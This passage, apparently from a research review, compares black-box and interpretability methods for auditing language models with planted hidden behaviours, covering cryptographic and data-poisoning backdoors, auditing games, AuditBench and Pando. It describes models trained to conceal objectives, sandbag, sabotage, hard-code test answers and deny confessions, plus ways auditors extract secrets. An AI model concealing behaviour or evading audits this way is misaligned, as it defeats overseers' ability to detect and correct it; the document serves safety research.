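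The remedies Goldwasser and colleagues discuss don't involve reading the weights. A client could require proof that the trainer followed the agreed procedure and used truly random numbers. Or the client could average the model's answers over slightly altered copies of each input, which takes only queries. Averaging neutralises the backdoor if the alterations are larger than the change that activates it, but a trainer who knows the size of the alterations can design a backdoor that is activated by a larger change.

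### What an attacker can hide with poisoned data

Most backdoors in language model research come from poisoned training data. The attacker adds examples that pair a trigger with bad behaviour, and ordinary training on them produces the backdoor. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that this method cannot produce the asymmetry of a digital signature if the rule for what counts as a trigger affects training only through the labels on the examples.

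If training on the attacker's examples installs the rule, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training procedure and obtain a model that recognises the triggers equally well. The attacker therefore cannot use training to install a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn. Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. When the attacker's secret was a single position in the input, the attacker could install the rule and the defender could reconstruct it. When the secret made the rule as hard to learn as a cryptographic problem, neither did better than chance.

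Kaneko presents this as a result about white-box defenders, but the central step repeats the attacker's training without using the weights of the suspect model. The defender needs labelled examples of triggers, which the weights do not automatically provide. The theorem also concerns reconstructing a rule, which is different from detecting that one exists. Researchers have tried probes, among other methods, to detect backdoors without any known triggers.

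### How much an internal signal can add

In the backdoor results, internals are either decisive or useless. Between these extremes, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, give a formula for the most that an internal signal could improve predictions of a model's behaviour. Suppose an evaluator wants to predict a model's yes-or-no answer Y to a new input X. The evaluator already has D, a record of earlier questions and answers, and V, whatever explanation the model gives of itself. A white-box method then supplies a signal W. Proposition 2.1 compares the best possible accuracy with and without W:

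gain in accuracy ≤ √( I(Y; W | D, V, X) / 2 )

The quantity under the root is conditional mutual information, which measures how much W reduces the uncertainty about Y for an evaluator who already has D, V and X. If W adds nothing to what the evaluator already has, the gain is zero. The unit is the nat, and a fair coin toss has about 0.69 nats of uncertainty. If W supplies 0.005 nats, the bound is √0.0025 = 0.05, so even a perfect predictor could gain at most 5 percentage points.

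The proof bounds how much a signal W can improve a prediction. Without W, the best predictor picks whichever answer is more likely. Learning W moves the probability of "yes" up or down, and accuracy cannot rise by more than the average size of that movement. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, then bounds that average in terms of mutual information.

The actual gain can be much smaller than the bound. Suppose the evaluator gives "yes" a probability of 90%, and seeing W changes this to 85% or 95% with equal chance. W carries about 0.014 nats of information, so the bound allows a gain of 8.5 points. But the best prediction is "yes" either way, so accuracy does not improve. For a signal that settles a fair coin toss, the bound is 59 points, although the largest possible gain is 50. The formula is most useful for showing that a nearly uninformative signal cannot help much. It guarantees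 a gain below one point only if the signal carries less than 0.0002 nats, which would be difficult to measure for a real model.

The bound also depends on how much the evaluator has already asked. Zhong and colleagues allowed ten questions in their experiments. With more questions, D contains more, and W usually adds less. In the extreme case, the evaluator gives the model X itself and reads the answer. If the model always gives the same answer to the same input, W then adds nothing about Y. Internals can therefore help predict an output only when the evaluator has not obtained it, whether because queries are expensive, the input has not yet arisen, or nobody knows which of many possible inputs to try.

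The value of an activation likewise depends on who reads it. Someone who holds the weights and the input could calculate every activation, so for that person

I(Y; activations | weights, X) = 0

Someone who has the model's weights can save computation by reading the activations but gains no information. A customer who has never had the weights could learn something from an activation that the text does not reveal.

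Saving computation can still matter a great deal. The weights of the network with a lattice-based backdoor contain enough information to expose it. An inspector with unlimited time could find the backdoor by searching all possible secret directions, but lacks a fast way to do so. Researchers similarly use probes and sparse autoencoders to try to read, with little computation, information that the weights and the input already determine.

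### Why capability is different

Theoretical results about capability are much more favorable to external methods. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it performs the same number of rounds of computation before each token, however long the problem is. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that this restricts a single pass to problems that circuits of constant depth can solve. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory is correct, a single pass cannot follow five cups through an arbitrarily long series of swaps and give their final order. A deeper model may handle a longer series, but a model of any fixed depth will fail once the series is long enough.

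Writing down intermediate steps removes this limit. After each swap, the model writes the new order of the cups, so the next step requires only the latest line. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that if the number of written steps may grow as a power of the input's length, transformers can solve exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Suitable weights therefore exist, but training may not find them.

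*Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) shows that a language model with external memory can simulate a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Schuurmans connected a Google model to an external memory and wrote prompts for the simulation, without changing the model's weights. The result depends largely on the memory, because even a very simple controller becomes universal with unlimited storage, and it doesn't imply that the model would run a long program quickly or without mistakes. But it does mean that a model's fixed depth is no reason to seek white-box access, because text and external storage can supply the extra computation steps.

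No scaffolding can make the signature backdoor detectable through black-box access. An agent loop that sends queries, keeps notes and runs code is still an efficient program limited to the model's inputs and outputs, and no such program can find the backdoor.

### Proofs from the weights

Access to the weights makes it possible to prove something about a model's behavior on every input without running the model on each one. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) did this for 151 very small transformers trained to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, and the models were right on 99.92% of them on average.

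With so few inputs, the simplest proof is a black-box one that runs the model on all of them. It gives the exact accuracy and lists every failure. This is infeasible for language models, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^50 different ten-token prompts.

To shorten the proof, Gross and colleagues worked out how the models do the task. The attention block gives each number about 3.4 times the weight of the number one below it, and copies the number with the most weight into the output. Separating the calculation into these parts allows a shortcut, because the mathematics of attention guarantees that a model that is right on all the related sequences with at most three distinct numbers is also right on the original sequence of four. Shorter proofs replace parts of the model with simpler approximations and assume that whatever the approximations leave out does as much damage as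 possible.

| Proof | Operations needed | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Separate the parts, check sequences with at most three distinct numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use approximations based on how attention works | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a method for combining errors more tightly | about 2 million | 34.9% |

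The second proof needs about four million times less computation than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. This is an advantage of white-box access, since nobody could derive the shortcut from outputs alone. But the proof guarantees only average accuracy over all inputs. With an accuracy of at least 95.3%, the model could still be wrong on up to 790,000 sequences, which is more than enough for a backdoor.

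These methods have been applied only to models far simpler than a working language model. The models had one layer with a single attention head and no feed-forward blocks, which make up much of a normal transformer. Gross and colleagues repeated the work on 604 more models with inputs of different lengths, but the main obstacle is depth and complexity. Each approximation leaves a small error, and unless researchers know how the errors combine, they must assume the worst case in the proof. When Gross and colleagues approximated several matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why errors don't build up in a real network.

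A proof also requires an exact definition of success. The task "output the largest number" has one, but nobody has written one for honesty or harmlessness. A proof that used a poor substitute could be valid without showing that a model is honest or harmless, just as a Lean proof can be correct but prove the wrong statement.

One way around the problem of errors is to estimate how often a failure occurs instead of seeking certainty. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared two ways of doing this in small transformers, for outputs too rare to find by random sampling. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the output, then corrects the estimate for the bias introduced by the search. Activation extrapolation fits a probability distribution to the model's internal scores and uses its tail to estimate the output's probability.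 Both did better than random sampling, and importance sampling did best.

A follow-up, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), considers probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. One method it examines splits each activation into a part that favours the rare output and a remainder, then recombines parts from different inputs, so ten thousand inputs give a hundred million combinations. The estimate can be biased because the two parts may not be independent, and the model might never compute some of the combinations on any real input.

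*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that estimates a network's average output without using sample inputs. An MLP is a network made only of layers like a transformer's feed-forward blocks. The method starts from a mathematical description of the inputs and calculates, layer by layer, the average of each activation, how activations vary together and, in versions that use more computation, how far their distribution departs from a bell curve. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, its squared error was in some cases over 100 times smaller than that of random sampling with the same amount of computation. Its advantage was greater when estimating the probability of rarer events, where black-box testing is weakest.

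All three papers estimate the failure rate for a specified distribution of inputs, so their results have the same limitation as the 3/n rule when actual use differs from that distribution. Wu and colleagues also worked mainly with networks with random weights, and fed them random numbers. The distribution of real prompts to a trained language model has no simple formula from which such a calculation could start.

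## Audits of models with a planted hidden behaviour

To find out whether an audit would catch a hidden fault, researchers need a model whose fault they already know. They usually fine-tune an ordinary model until it behaves badly in a particular way, then train it not to admit this. They call the result a model organism, by analogy with the mice and fruit flies that biologists study. In an auditing game, one group plants the fault and another tries to find it without being told what it is. The organisers can then compare tools by how often investigators find the fault with each.

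The investigators can ask the model anything, but they don't know which questions would reveal the fault. This is one of the cases where access to the model's internals could, in theory, help.

### A hidden objective and its training data

Language models often learn from a reward model, a program that predicts how people would rate an answer. Reward models make mistakes, which a language model can learn to exploit. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit such mistakes and conceal that it was doing so, then had four teams investigate it. Three of the four found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

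Four results are too few to show which tools mattered, and a team that has learned the answer cannot play again. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Anthropic repeated the game with AI agents, which can start afresh any number of times. Each agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts. Agents tended to fixate on their early guesses, so the researchers ran many in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the rate to 42%. In one run, an agent used the interpretability tools to hypothesise that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by asking the model questions.

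Anthropic found that the interpretability tools and semantic search, which searches the training data by meaning, were both key to winning. Casper and colleagues classify training data as outside-the-box access, so this success does not show how much access to weights and activations contributed on its own.

The data in such a game can also be unusually revealing. Sheshadri and colleagues credit the game with the idea of planting a behaviour through documents that describe it. They reprint a sample, an invented account of an Oxford study in which reward models favour answers that people dislike and chocolate turns up in unsuitable recipes. An investigator who can search such documents can almost look up the answer, but a fault that arises by accident would rarely come with a written description. Anthropic also used the game to develop its agents, so the success rates may not carry over to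 other models.

Audits are much harder when a model conceals its behaviour. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic openly and did not flag either of two harmless ones. By contrast, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) found that black-box access was not enough to identify models that underperformed on purpose.

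### Three kinds of secret

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) compared black-box and white-box methods on models that use a piece of knowledge but deny having it. One model gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without ever saying it. Another receives an ordinary question and an instruction in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. It follows the instruction, for example by answering in Polish, but won't reveal what it says. A third answers as though the user were a woman, or in another version a man, but says it has no information about the user's gender.

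A smaller language model acted as the auditor. It was given the kind of secret to look for, one question and answer, and the output of one method. For the word and the gender, the score is the percentage of correct guesses. For the instruction, the auditor made five guesses, and GPT-4 rated how close the best one was to the actual instruction.

The most successful black-box methods change the text that the model continues. In prefilling, the researcher writes the opening of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and the model writes the rest. In user persona sampling, the model writes the user's next message. The idea is that training for secrecy mainly affects what the model writes as the assistant, so it may reveal the secret when writing as the user.

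The white-box methods included the logit lens, sparse autoencoders, and a direct comparison of activations with the embeddings of individual tokens. The researchers also tried adding random noise to the activations, in the hope of disrupting whatever made the model conceal its secret, but this had little effect. When the questions asked for the secret directly, the scores were:

| What the auditor saw | Secret word | Coded instruction | User's gender |
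|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer only | 1.1 | 13.4 | 50.5 |
| Also the best white-box method | 4.1 | 52.2 | 87.0 |
| Also a prefilled answer | 4.3 | 95.9 | 95.5 |
| Also a message written as the user | 7.2 | 96.8 | 97.7 |

White-box methods did better than reading the answer alone, but user persona sampling did better than both on every secret. The best white-box method varied by secret. Descriptions of sparse autoencoder features worked best for gender, but for the coded instruction they scored 26.3, half the score of the comparison with token embeddings. An auditor who did not know what kind of secret to expect would not know which method's output to trust.

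No technique worked well on the secret word. The model can refuse a direct request without using the word, so there is little to find in the activations. Its training had also strongly suppressed the English word, and prefilling worked notably better when the researchers asked for the word in another language.

White-box methods looked much stronger on ordinary requests. When the word model gave a hint, the auditor guessed the word 42.1% of the time from the hint alone and 85.1% of the time with the activation comparison. Cywiński and colleagues also ran the same tools on the original model, which had no secret. The auditor then guessed the word less often than with no tool, so the useful information did come from the secret. But they did not run prefilling or user persona sampling on these ordinary requests. They also acknowledge that a longer conversation could uncover the secrets, and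 if the word were "gold", a player who asked for several hints would probably guess it.

The coded instruction is artificial in another way, because a free Base64 decoder would reveal it at once and the researchers deliberately chose an auditor that couldn't decode it.

Prefilling and user persona sampling are black-box methods, but Cywiński and colleagues note that user persona sampling goes beyond standard access because the model has to complete the user's message. A company could let outside assessors use it without giving them weights or activations.

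### How AuditBench works

Each of the earlier games covered only a few models. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56, all from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and all playing a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some appear in most conversations, such as flattering the user or promoting itself. Others appear only in certain circumstances, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, inserting messages about AI welfare when the model believes it is producing training data, or making up citations when asked for sources on AI safety.

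Each behaviour was planted in two ways. Half of the models learned from demonstrations: 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned from 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. Training on these documents was enough to make a model show the behaviour when playing PRISM-4.

Many of the models then admitted the behaviour when asked. Sheshadri and colleagues reported in March 2026 that models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts, while models trained on demonstrations confessed on about 9%. The researchers then trained the models not to confess. An automated attacker first extracted confessions with prompts and prefilled answers, and another model rewrote the replies to remove the confessions. Some models learned to imitate the rewritten replies through supervised fine-tuning.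 Others were trained with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which also penalises the original confessions. KTO produced the more secretive models.

With two ways of planting and two of concealing, there are four versions of each behaviour. An investigator agent, run by Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each one. By default it could only write instructions and messages and hold conversations. In 12 other configurations, it also had one extra tool:

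- four black-box tools: prefilling, user persona sampling, completion of plain text with no chat format, and transcripts from Petri, an automated program that tests models in invented scenarios
- three scaffolded versions of the sampling tools, in which a helper model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs at a time and runs them all
- five white-box tools: sparse autoencoders, the logit lens, activation oracles (a kind of activation verbaliser), and steering vectors of two kinds, one intended to make the model more honest and the other to imitate the effect of a prefilled confession.

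The experiment consisted of 11,648 investigations, 16 for each combination of model and configuration. The agent made ten predictions at the end of each investigation, which counted as a success if any of them described the planted behaviour. An agent could therefore succeed with nine wrong predictions, which would be a serious problem in a real audit.

### Which tools helped

The default investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The simple sampling tools did not help, with rates between 34.5% and 35.0%. Their scaffolded versions did much better, at 51.6% for prefilling, 53.2% for user persona sampling and 58.0% for text completion. The scaffolded versions improved on the simple tools by generating many varied inputs automatically, with no additional access to the model.

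The effect of the white-box tools depended on how the researchers had trained the target. This table gives the average change from the default success rate, in percentage points, across all five:

| How the behaviour was planted | Concealed by supervised fine-tuning | Concealed by KTO |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | +6.7 | −3.5 |
| Demonstrations | less than 1 either way | −3.8 |

The only clear gain was on the targets that were easiest to audit, where the success rate rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. On these targets, activation oracles and the steering vectors that imitate a prefilled confession each beat the default on 8 of the 14 behaviours. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped little on any type of target. Steering towards honesty sharply lowered the overall success rate, to 22.3%.

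The success of black-box tools also depended on how the target was trained. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% of runs on the easiest targets, but these models had learned from documents, and having a model write documents may simply bring out what it read. On models that had learned from demonstrations and then had KTO training, 9 of the 12 tools did worse than the default, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 points. If models with real hidden faults resemble these, AuditBench has no good tool for them, either white-box or black-box.

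The comparison also gave the scaffolded tools some advantages. The agent could give them a hint and run up to 100 new inputs on the subject of that hint. The sparse autoencoder, logit lens and oracle tools accepted no instructions and always returned readings from the same 50 general prompts, so an agent that suspected a bias about regulation could not look at the activations while the model discussed regulation.

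AuditBench also never gave an agent a white-box tool and a scaffolded black-box tool together. Its results therefore show that white-box tools do worse than scaffolded black-box tools when each is used alone, but not whether they would find anything the scaffolded tools miss.

### A hidden bias against regulation

One model's answers are sceptical of AI regulation, but only when they discuss specific legislation. In the version trained on documents and then with supervised fine-tuning, the default agent found the bias in only 1 of 16 runs. General questions did not reveal it, and the agent had no particular reason to ask about legislation.

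The agent succeeded in 8 of 16 runs when it had a sparse autoencoder. The tool listed active features related to AI governance, regulation and criticism of government. These features suggested AI policy as a subject, and the agent then established the bias through ordinary questions, finding that the model objected to rules for AI but not to other rules.

Audits succeeded in 14 of 16 runs with activation oracles, the best white-box method, and in 15 with each of the best black-box methods, scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion. A difference of one run is too small to rank them, so in this case the oracles matched the black-box methods but led to no discovery beyond theirs.

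The white-box results may also be slightly too favourable, because Sheshadri and colleagues chose the tools' settings using 12 of the models, including this one.

In another case, none of the white-box tools helped, but a black-box tool called scaffolded user persona sampling did. The model gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else, which the default agent rarely noticed. When the tool had the model write messages from imaginary users, those users said they worked at Anthropic, because the model's training conversations had contained such users. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies. It identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the version trained on documents and 14 of 16 on the version trained on demonstrations. Both versions had also been trained, with supervised fine-tuning, not to confess the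 behaviour.

### From evidence to a correct answer

Some tools produce good evidence but barely help the agent that uses them, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. They measured evidence quality separately by running each tool on a fixed set of prompts and having a language model judge whether the output pointed to the planted behaviour. The judge had the right answer, so its task was much easier than the agent's.

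The gap exists partly because agents neglect their tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. When agents had prefilling, they often made the model begin with words it would probably have used anyway, which revealed nothing. The scaffolded versions take these decisions away from the agent, which helps explain their success.

Misleading evidence also takes up time. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they did not have, which the agents then investigated. Agents that read the Petri transcripts questioned the target about a third as often as the default agent, and half of them tested ideas taken from the transcripts, such as a desire for self-preservation. They identified the model that defers to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for the default agent, but identified the animal welfare model in only 37, compared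 with 60. A tool can improve results on one behaviour while making them worse overall.

Even relevant evidence may not lead auditing agents to the right explanation. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder identified features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agents then asked general questions about puzzles and code. Agents can also misread evidence from transcripts. Another model becomes steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation, and agents mistook this for flattery even when their transcript summaries described the growing enthusiasm.

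The gap may shrink as agents improve, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect further work on the tools to help. But agents that handle evidence better would also get more out of black-box tools, so the ranking might not change. In a later project on behaviour that had not been planted, Anthropic found that tools for reading activations gave agents no advantage over reading the transcript.

### What critics concluded

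The results provoked an argument online about whether interpretability is useful for audits at all. The training against confession weakened white-box tools about as much as black-box tools, which one critic had considered very unlikely. The training used only prompts and prefilled answers, so it should have weakened black-box tools while leaving the information in the activations for white-box tools to find. The critic took the result as substantial evidence against white-box tools for auditing, but still thought they might help to detect a model with coherent goals of its own.

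Another participant agreed that the current methods had done badly but objected to blaming white-box methods as a whole. Researchers have tried only a small part of what white-box access permits. The same is true of black-box methods, so better ones could appear on either side. This reasoning is valid, and AuditBench's fixed prompts are one obvious thing to change. But advocates of white-box auditing still need experiments to support their hope for better methods, since the best available ones had a fair chance on the easiest targets and lost there too.

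### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

A more general objection is that model organisms may be unrealistically easy to read from inside. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared 33 fine-tuned models with the originals from which researchers had made them. They ran both versions on 10,000 passages of ordinary web text that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. For each of the first five tokens, they subtracted one activation from the other and averaged the result over all the passages:

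average difference = average of (fine-tuned activation − original activation)

This average difference clearly showed what the model had learned. It would have contained little of interest if fine-tuning had affected only the relevant subjects. For a model that had come to prefer cats by training on lists of numbers, the difference decoded to tokens such as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the difference was added back to the activations as a steering vector, the model answered a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with something about a "cozy cat coffee". Steered in the same way, a model trained on false facts about baking answered the same request with a recipe.

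The researchers then gave these readings to an agent and compared it with agents that could only chat with the two models. The agent with the readings was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. This is among the largest reported advantages of white-box access, but the method requires the original model, which an investigator may not have.

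Minder and colleagues warn against taking this as a measure of what white-box access would achieve on ordinary models. They suspect overfitting, because every example in a narrow training set shares a theme and a model can do better in training by always leaning towards it. When they removed the average difference from the activations, the models did worse on their fine-tuning data and better on unrelated text. Mixing unrelated data into training mostly removed the traces, but sometimes also weakened the planted behaviour.

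Cywiński and colleagues ran into the same problem. For an earlier draft, they trained the word and gender models without any unrelated conversations, and white-box methods were unrealistically effective at revealing the secret word. They then retrained the models with ten times as much unrelated data as data about the secret.

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues compared two versions of a model through their outputs alone, and the title of their 2026 paper says that simple language model baselines are competitive. A tester with access to both versions can send them the same prompts and have a third model describe how the answers differ. Much of the advantage in comparing versions may therefore come from being able to query the original model, which does not require reading its activations.

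### How the training recipe changes the result

Mistakes in making a model organism can affect an audit in less obvious ways. Some of AuditBench's KTO models originally invented a reply from the user after finishing an answer, a fault that nobody had planted. It arose because an average of 11.2% of the KTO training pairs contained a user's message where the assistant's answer should have been. Sheshadri and colleagues found the fault by having a language model read 11,060 transcripts, 20.3% of which showed it. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. In the worst affected model, the share of test responses with invented replies fell from 66.3% to 0.6%. A text monitor was enough to find the fault, though the researchers could also trace its cause because they had the training data.

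In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined the effects of training more systematically. They argue that a model organism should keep the original model's knowledge and conversational ability, and that neither its written reasoning nor its activations should give it away. All 11 earlier projects they reviewed had measured whether the planted behaviour was present, but none had fully measured the quality of ordinary conversation.

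Narrow fine-tuning can make white-box methods look more useful than they are by leaving obvious traces, or less useful by damaging the model. In one suite of 19 small models with harmless quirks, the logit lens worked better on the models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a rank correlation of 0.76. A similar pattern appeared after 80 of the models from Pando, the suite by Zhong and colleagues, were retrained.

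Wang and colleagues also built 163 medical models with planted biases. Some tended to diagnose women with rheumatoid arthritis, some recommended aggressive treatment for young patients, and others chose low doses for Asian patients. The auditor saw the model's answers and written reasoning in every run and had a white-box tool in only some, so this comparison does measure what white-box access adds to a black-box audit. All three white-box tools improved the auditor's findings on the racial bias, but steering towards honesty lowered the auditor's score for the age bias by 0.21 on a five-point scale.

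The black-box auditor did better the more often a model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning, with a correlation of 0.79. This figure may partly reflect other differences between the three biases. General ability had no consistent effect. The racial bias was easier to detect from activations in models that had kept more medical knowledge, while the gender bias was harder to detect in models that had kept more conversational ability. These are correlations, so restoring a model's abilities would not necessarily make the bias easier to find.

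They disagree with Minder and colleagues about the remedy. Mixing ordinary conversations into the training made the medical models' written reasoning easier to tell from the original model's in all six comparisons, often because the models picked up the style of the added text. The activations of these models had almost no readable traces to begin with. Wang and colleagues instead recommend averaging the weights of the original and fine-tuned models:

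new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × fine-tuned weights

In one model with the age bias, setting q to 0.8 kept the bias about as strong as before and brought the model's other behaviour closer to the original. At 0.6 and below, the bias became too weak for the model to be useful in a test.

These findings make it harder to explain why white-box tools failed on AuditBench's KTO models. The extra training may have hidden the behaviour more thoroughly, or it may have made the tools less reliable by disturbing the activations. After the correction, Sheshadri and colleagues tested three of the KTO models that had learned from documents and found that they kept 95.4% of the original model's ability to follow instructions. This is evidence against severe general damage in those three models. The researchers reported no such test for the models that had learned from demonstrations, which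 were the hardest to audit.

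## Experiments that hold the outside information fixed

An interpretability tool can improve an audit without revealing anything about a model's internals. For example, AuditBench's activation-reading tools ran the target model on 50 prompts and reported what they found in its activations. If an agent with such a tool discovers a bias, the evidence may have come from the activations or from running 50 more prompts, since the answers alone could have shown the bias. Zhong and colleagues use the term "elicitation confounder" for an apparent gain from white-box access that actually comes from better questioning.

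A tool can also repeat information that is already in the transcript. For example, "The user is worried about tax" may accurately describe an activation, but someone who has read the user's message already knows it.

Researchers can rule out both problems by giving two predictors the same questions, answers and transcripts, but giving only one of them the tool's output.

### Decision rules planted in 720 models

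Zhong and colleagues designed Pando around this comparison. They fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. Each input lists ten fields, including the car's colour and horsepower. The decisions follow a hidden rule, which is a decision tree that uses one to four of these fields. A simple tree might accept red cars made after 2015 and cars of other colours made before 2015.

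A third of the models learned only to make decisions. Another third also learned to state the true reason for their decisions, and the rest learned to state a false reason that named fields the rule never uses. To get the stated reason, the researchers prefilled an answer with "yes, because" or "no, because".

Every predictor saw the same ten random inputs with the model's answers, plus the output of at most one tool run on those inputs. GPT-5.1 inferred a rule from this material, and GPT-4.1 applied the rule to 90 further inputs. The table gives the percentage of the model's decisions that they predicted correctly:

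| What the predictor received | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten questions and answers only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Also the model's stated reasons | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Also relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Also gradient attribution | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Also sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Also the logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
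| Also circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Relevance patching refines gradient attribution. It passes the difference between the scores of "yes" and "no" back through the layers to each part of the input, using rules meant to be less noisy than raw gradients. Anthropic used circuit tracing to study how Claude adds 36 and 59.

Asking the model for explanations worked best when they were true, and lowered accuracy when they weren't. Relevance patching was less accurate than asking for explanations when they were true, but it scored about the same in all three groups. That consistency matters to an auditor, who doesn't know in advance whether a model's explanations are true. Gradient attribution also helped in every group, by 2.6 to 2.9 points. The remaining internal methods mostly scored within about a point of using the questions and answers alone, though circuit tracing was 1.7 and 2.3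 points worse in two of the three groups. Each figure has a margin of error of about two points.

Zhong and colleagues also tried a program that used neither a language model nor any internals. It searched for decision trees consistent with the ten answers and took a vote among them. It scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5%, almost the same as relevance patching on the models that gave false explanations. The program had an advantage because it assumed that the rule was a tree, which nobody would know about a real model. But its score shows that GPT-5.1 had not used all the information in the ten answers, so a better outside analyst could have closed part of the gap.

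The predictors also could not choose their questions. A tester with black-box access can get information similar to a gradient by changing one field, such as the car's colour, and asking again. Zhong and colleagues name this adaptive questioning as the next step for the benchmark. With only three examples, relevance patching led by about ten points when explanations were absent or false, and its lead narrowed with more examples. Much of its benefit may therefore be that a tester needs to ask fewer questions.

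Relevance patching was better at finding which fields mattered than at recovering the whole rule. The researchers scored each inferred rule with F1, which is higher when the rule names the right fields and lower when it names wrong ones. Without explanations, F1 rose from 61.6% to 78.4%. For the most complex rules, it rose from 34.0% to 56.7%, but accuracy only rose from 57.2% to 60.8%. A rule with four fields contains 15 tests, and ten examples are too few to work out the thresholds. At most 60% of the decisions went the same way, so always guessing the more common answer would have been nearly as accurate.

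### What the readings tracked

To find out why most tools failed, Zhong and colleagues analysed the importance score that each one gave to each field. They used 80 car models and five fields with two possible values each. They then calculated how much of the variation in the scores came from which field it was, which value it had, and whether the hidden rule used it:

| Method | Which field | Its value | Whether the rule uses it |
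|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Gradient attribution | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Sparse autoencoder features chosen by gradient | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The logit lens score for a field is the average score the logit lens gives to the word that names the field. A word such as "colour" can score high in every model because the input mentions colour, whether or not the model uses colour to decide. Gradients measure the effect on the decision, so they stay low for a field that the model processes but doesn't use.

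The predictor therefore did not cause the sparse autoencoders' failure. The autoencoders' scores separated relevant from irrelevant fields no better than chance, while the gradient methods reached an AUROC above 0.79. The autoencoders came from a published set for the original Gemma models, so they may have had no feature for a rule planted later.

Better prompting did not help much either. Zhong and colleagues had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, spend about 25 hours and $600 trying 78 versions of the predictor. The best one was one or two points more accurate than relevance patching, and the agent found no new source of information in the model.

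Pando is easier than a real audit in that the model is small, the fields have labels, and each rule depends on a few of them. Success on it would not guarantee success elsewhere, but Zhong and colleagues think failure is a bad sign for harder cases. One reason for caution is that the fine-tuning may have damaged what the tools read, as Wang and colleagues suspected when they retrained 80 of the models.

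### A wrong range for a random number

Nobody planted the behaviours that Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, investigated. One concerns a script that contains this function:

randomNum(max, min) = Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min

randomNum(10, 2) picks a whole number from 0 to 9 and adds 2, so its result lies between 2 and 11. Google's Gemma-3-27B gave the range as 2 to 9, and it got the range wrong in 26 of 30 answers. The parameter names caused the mistake. When the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, the model got the range wrong in 1 of 30 answers. The names "upper" and "lower" also triggered the mistake, but "multiplier" and "offset" did not.

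An automated procedure called CHIVE found this case and thousands of others, mostly in real conversations between users and chatbots. It runs a model 30 times on each prompt, and an investigator, usually Claude Opus 4.6, looks for unexpected behaviour. The investigator then edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit.

Karvonen and colleagues turned the results into a prediction test. A predictor reads a transcript and a proposed edit, then estimates the probability that the edit would change how often the behaviour occurs. Edits that moved this rate by at least 50 percentage points count as mattering, and those that moved it by at most 15 count as not mattering. The edits that didn't matter are hard for the predictor to rule out, because the investigator had thought them promising enough to try.

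Some predictors could also make up to five calls to a tool that read the model's activations. The tools were an activation oracle, which answers questions about activations, a natural-language autoencoder, which describes them without being asked anything specific, and a sparse autoencoder. These are the AUROCs for 1,294 edits to Gemma's prompts:

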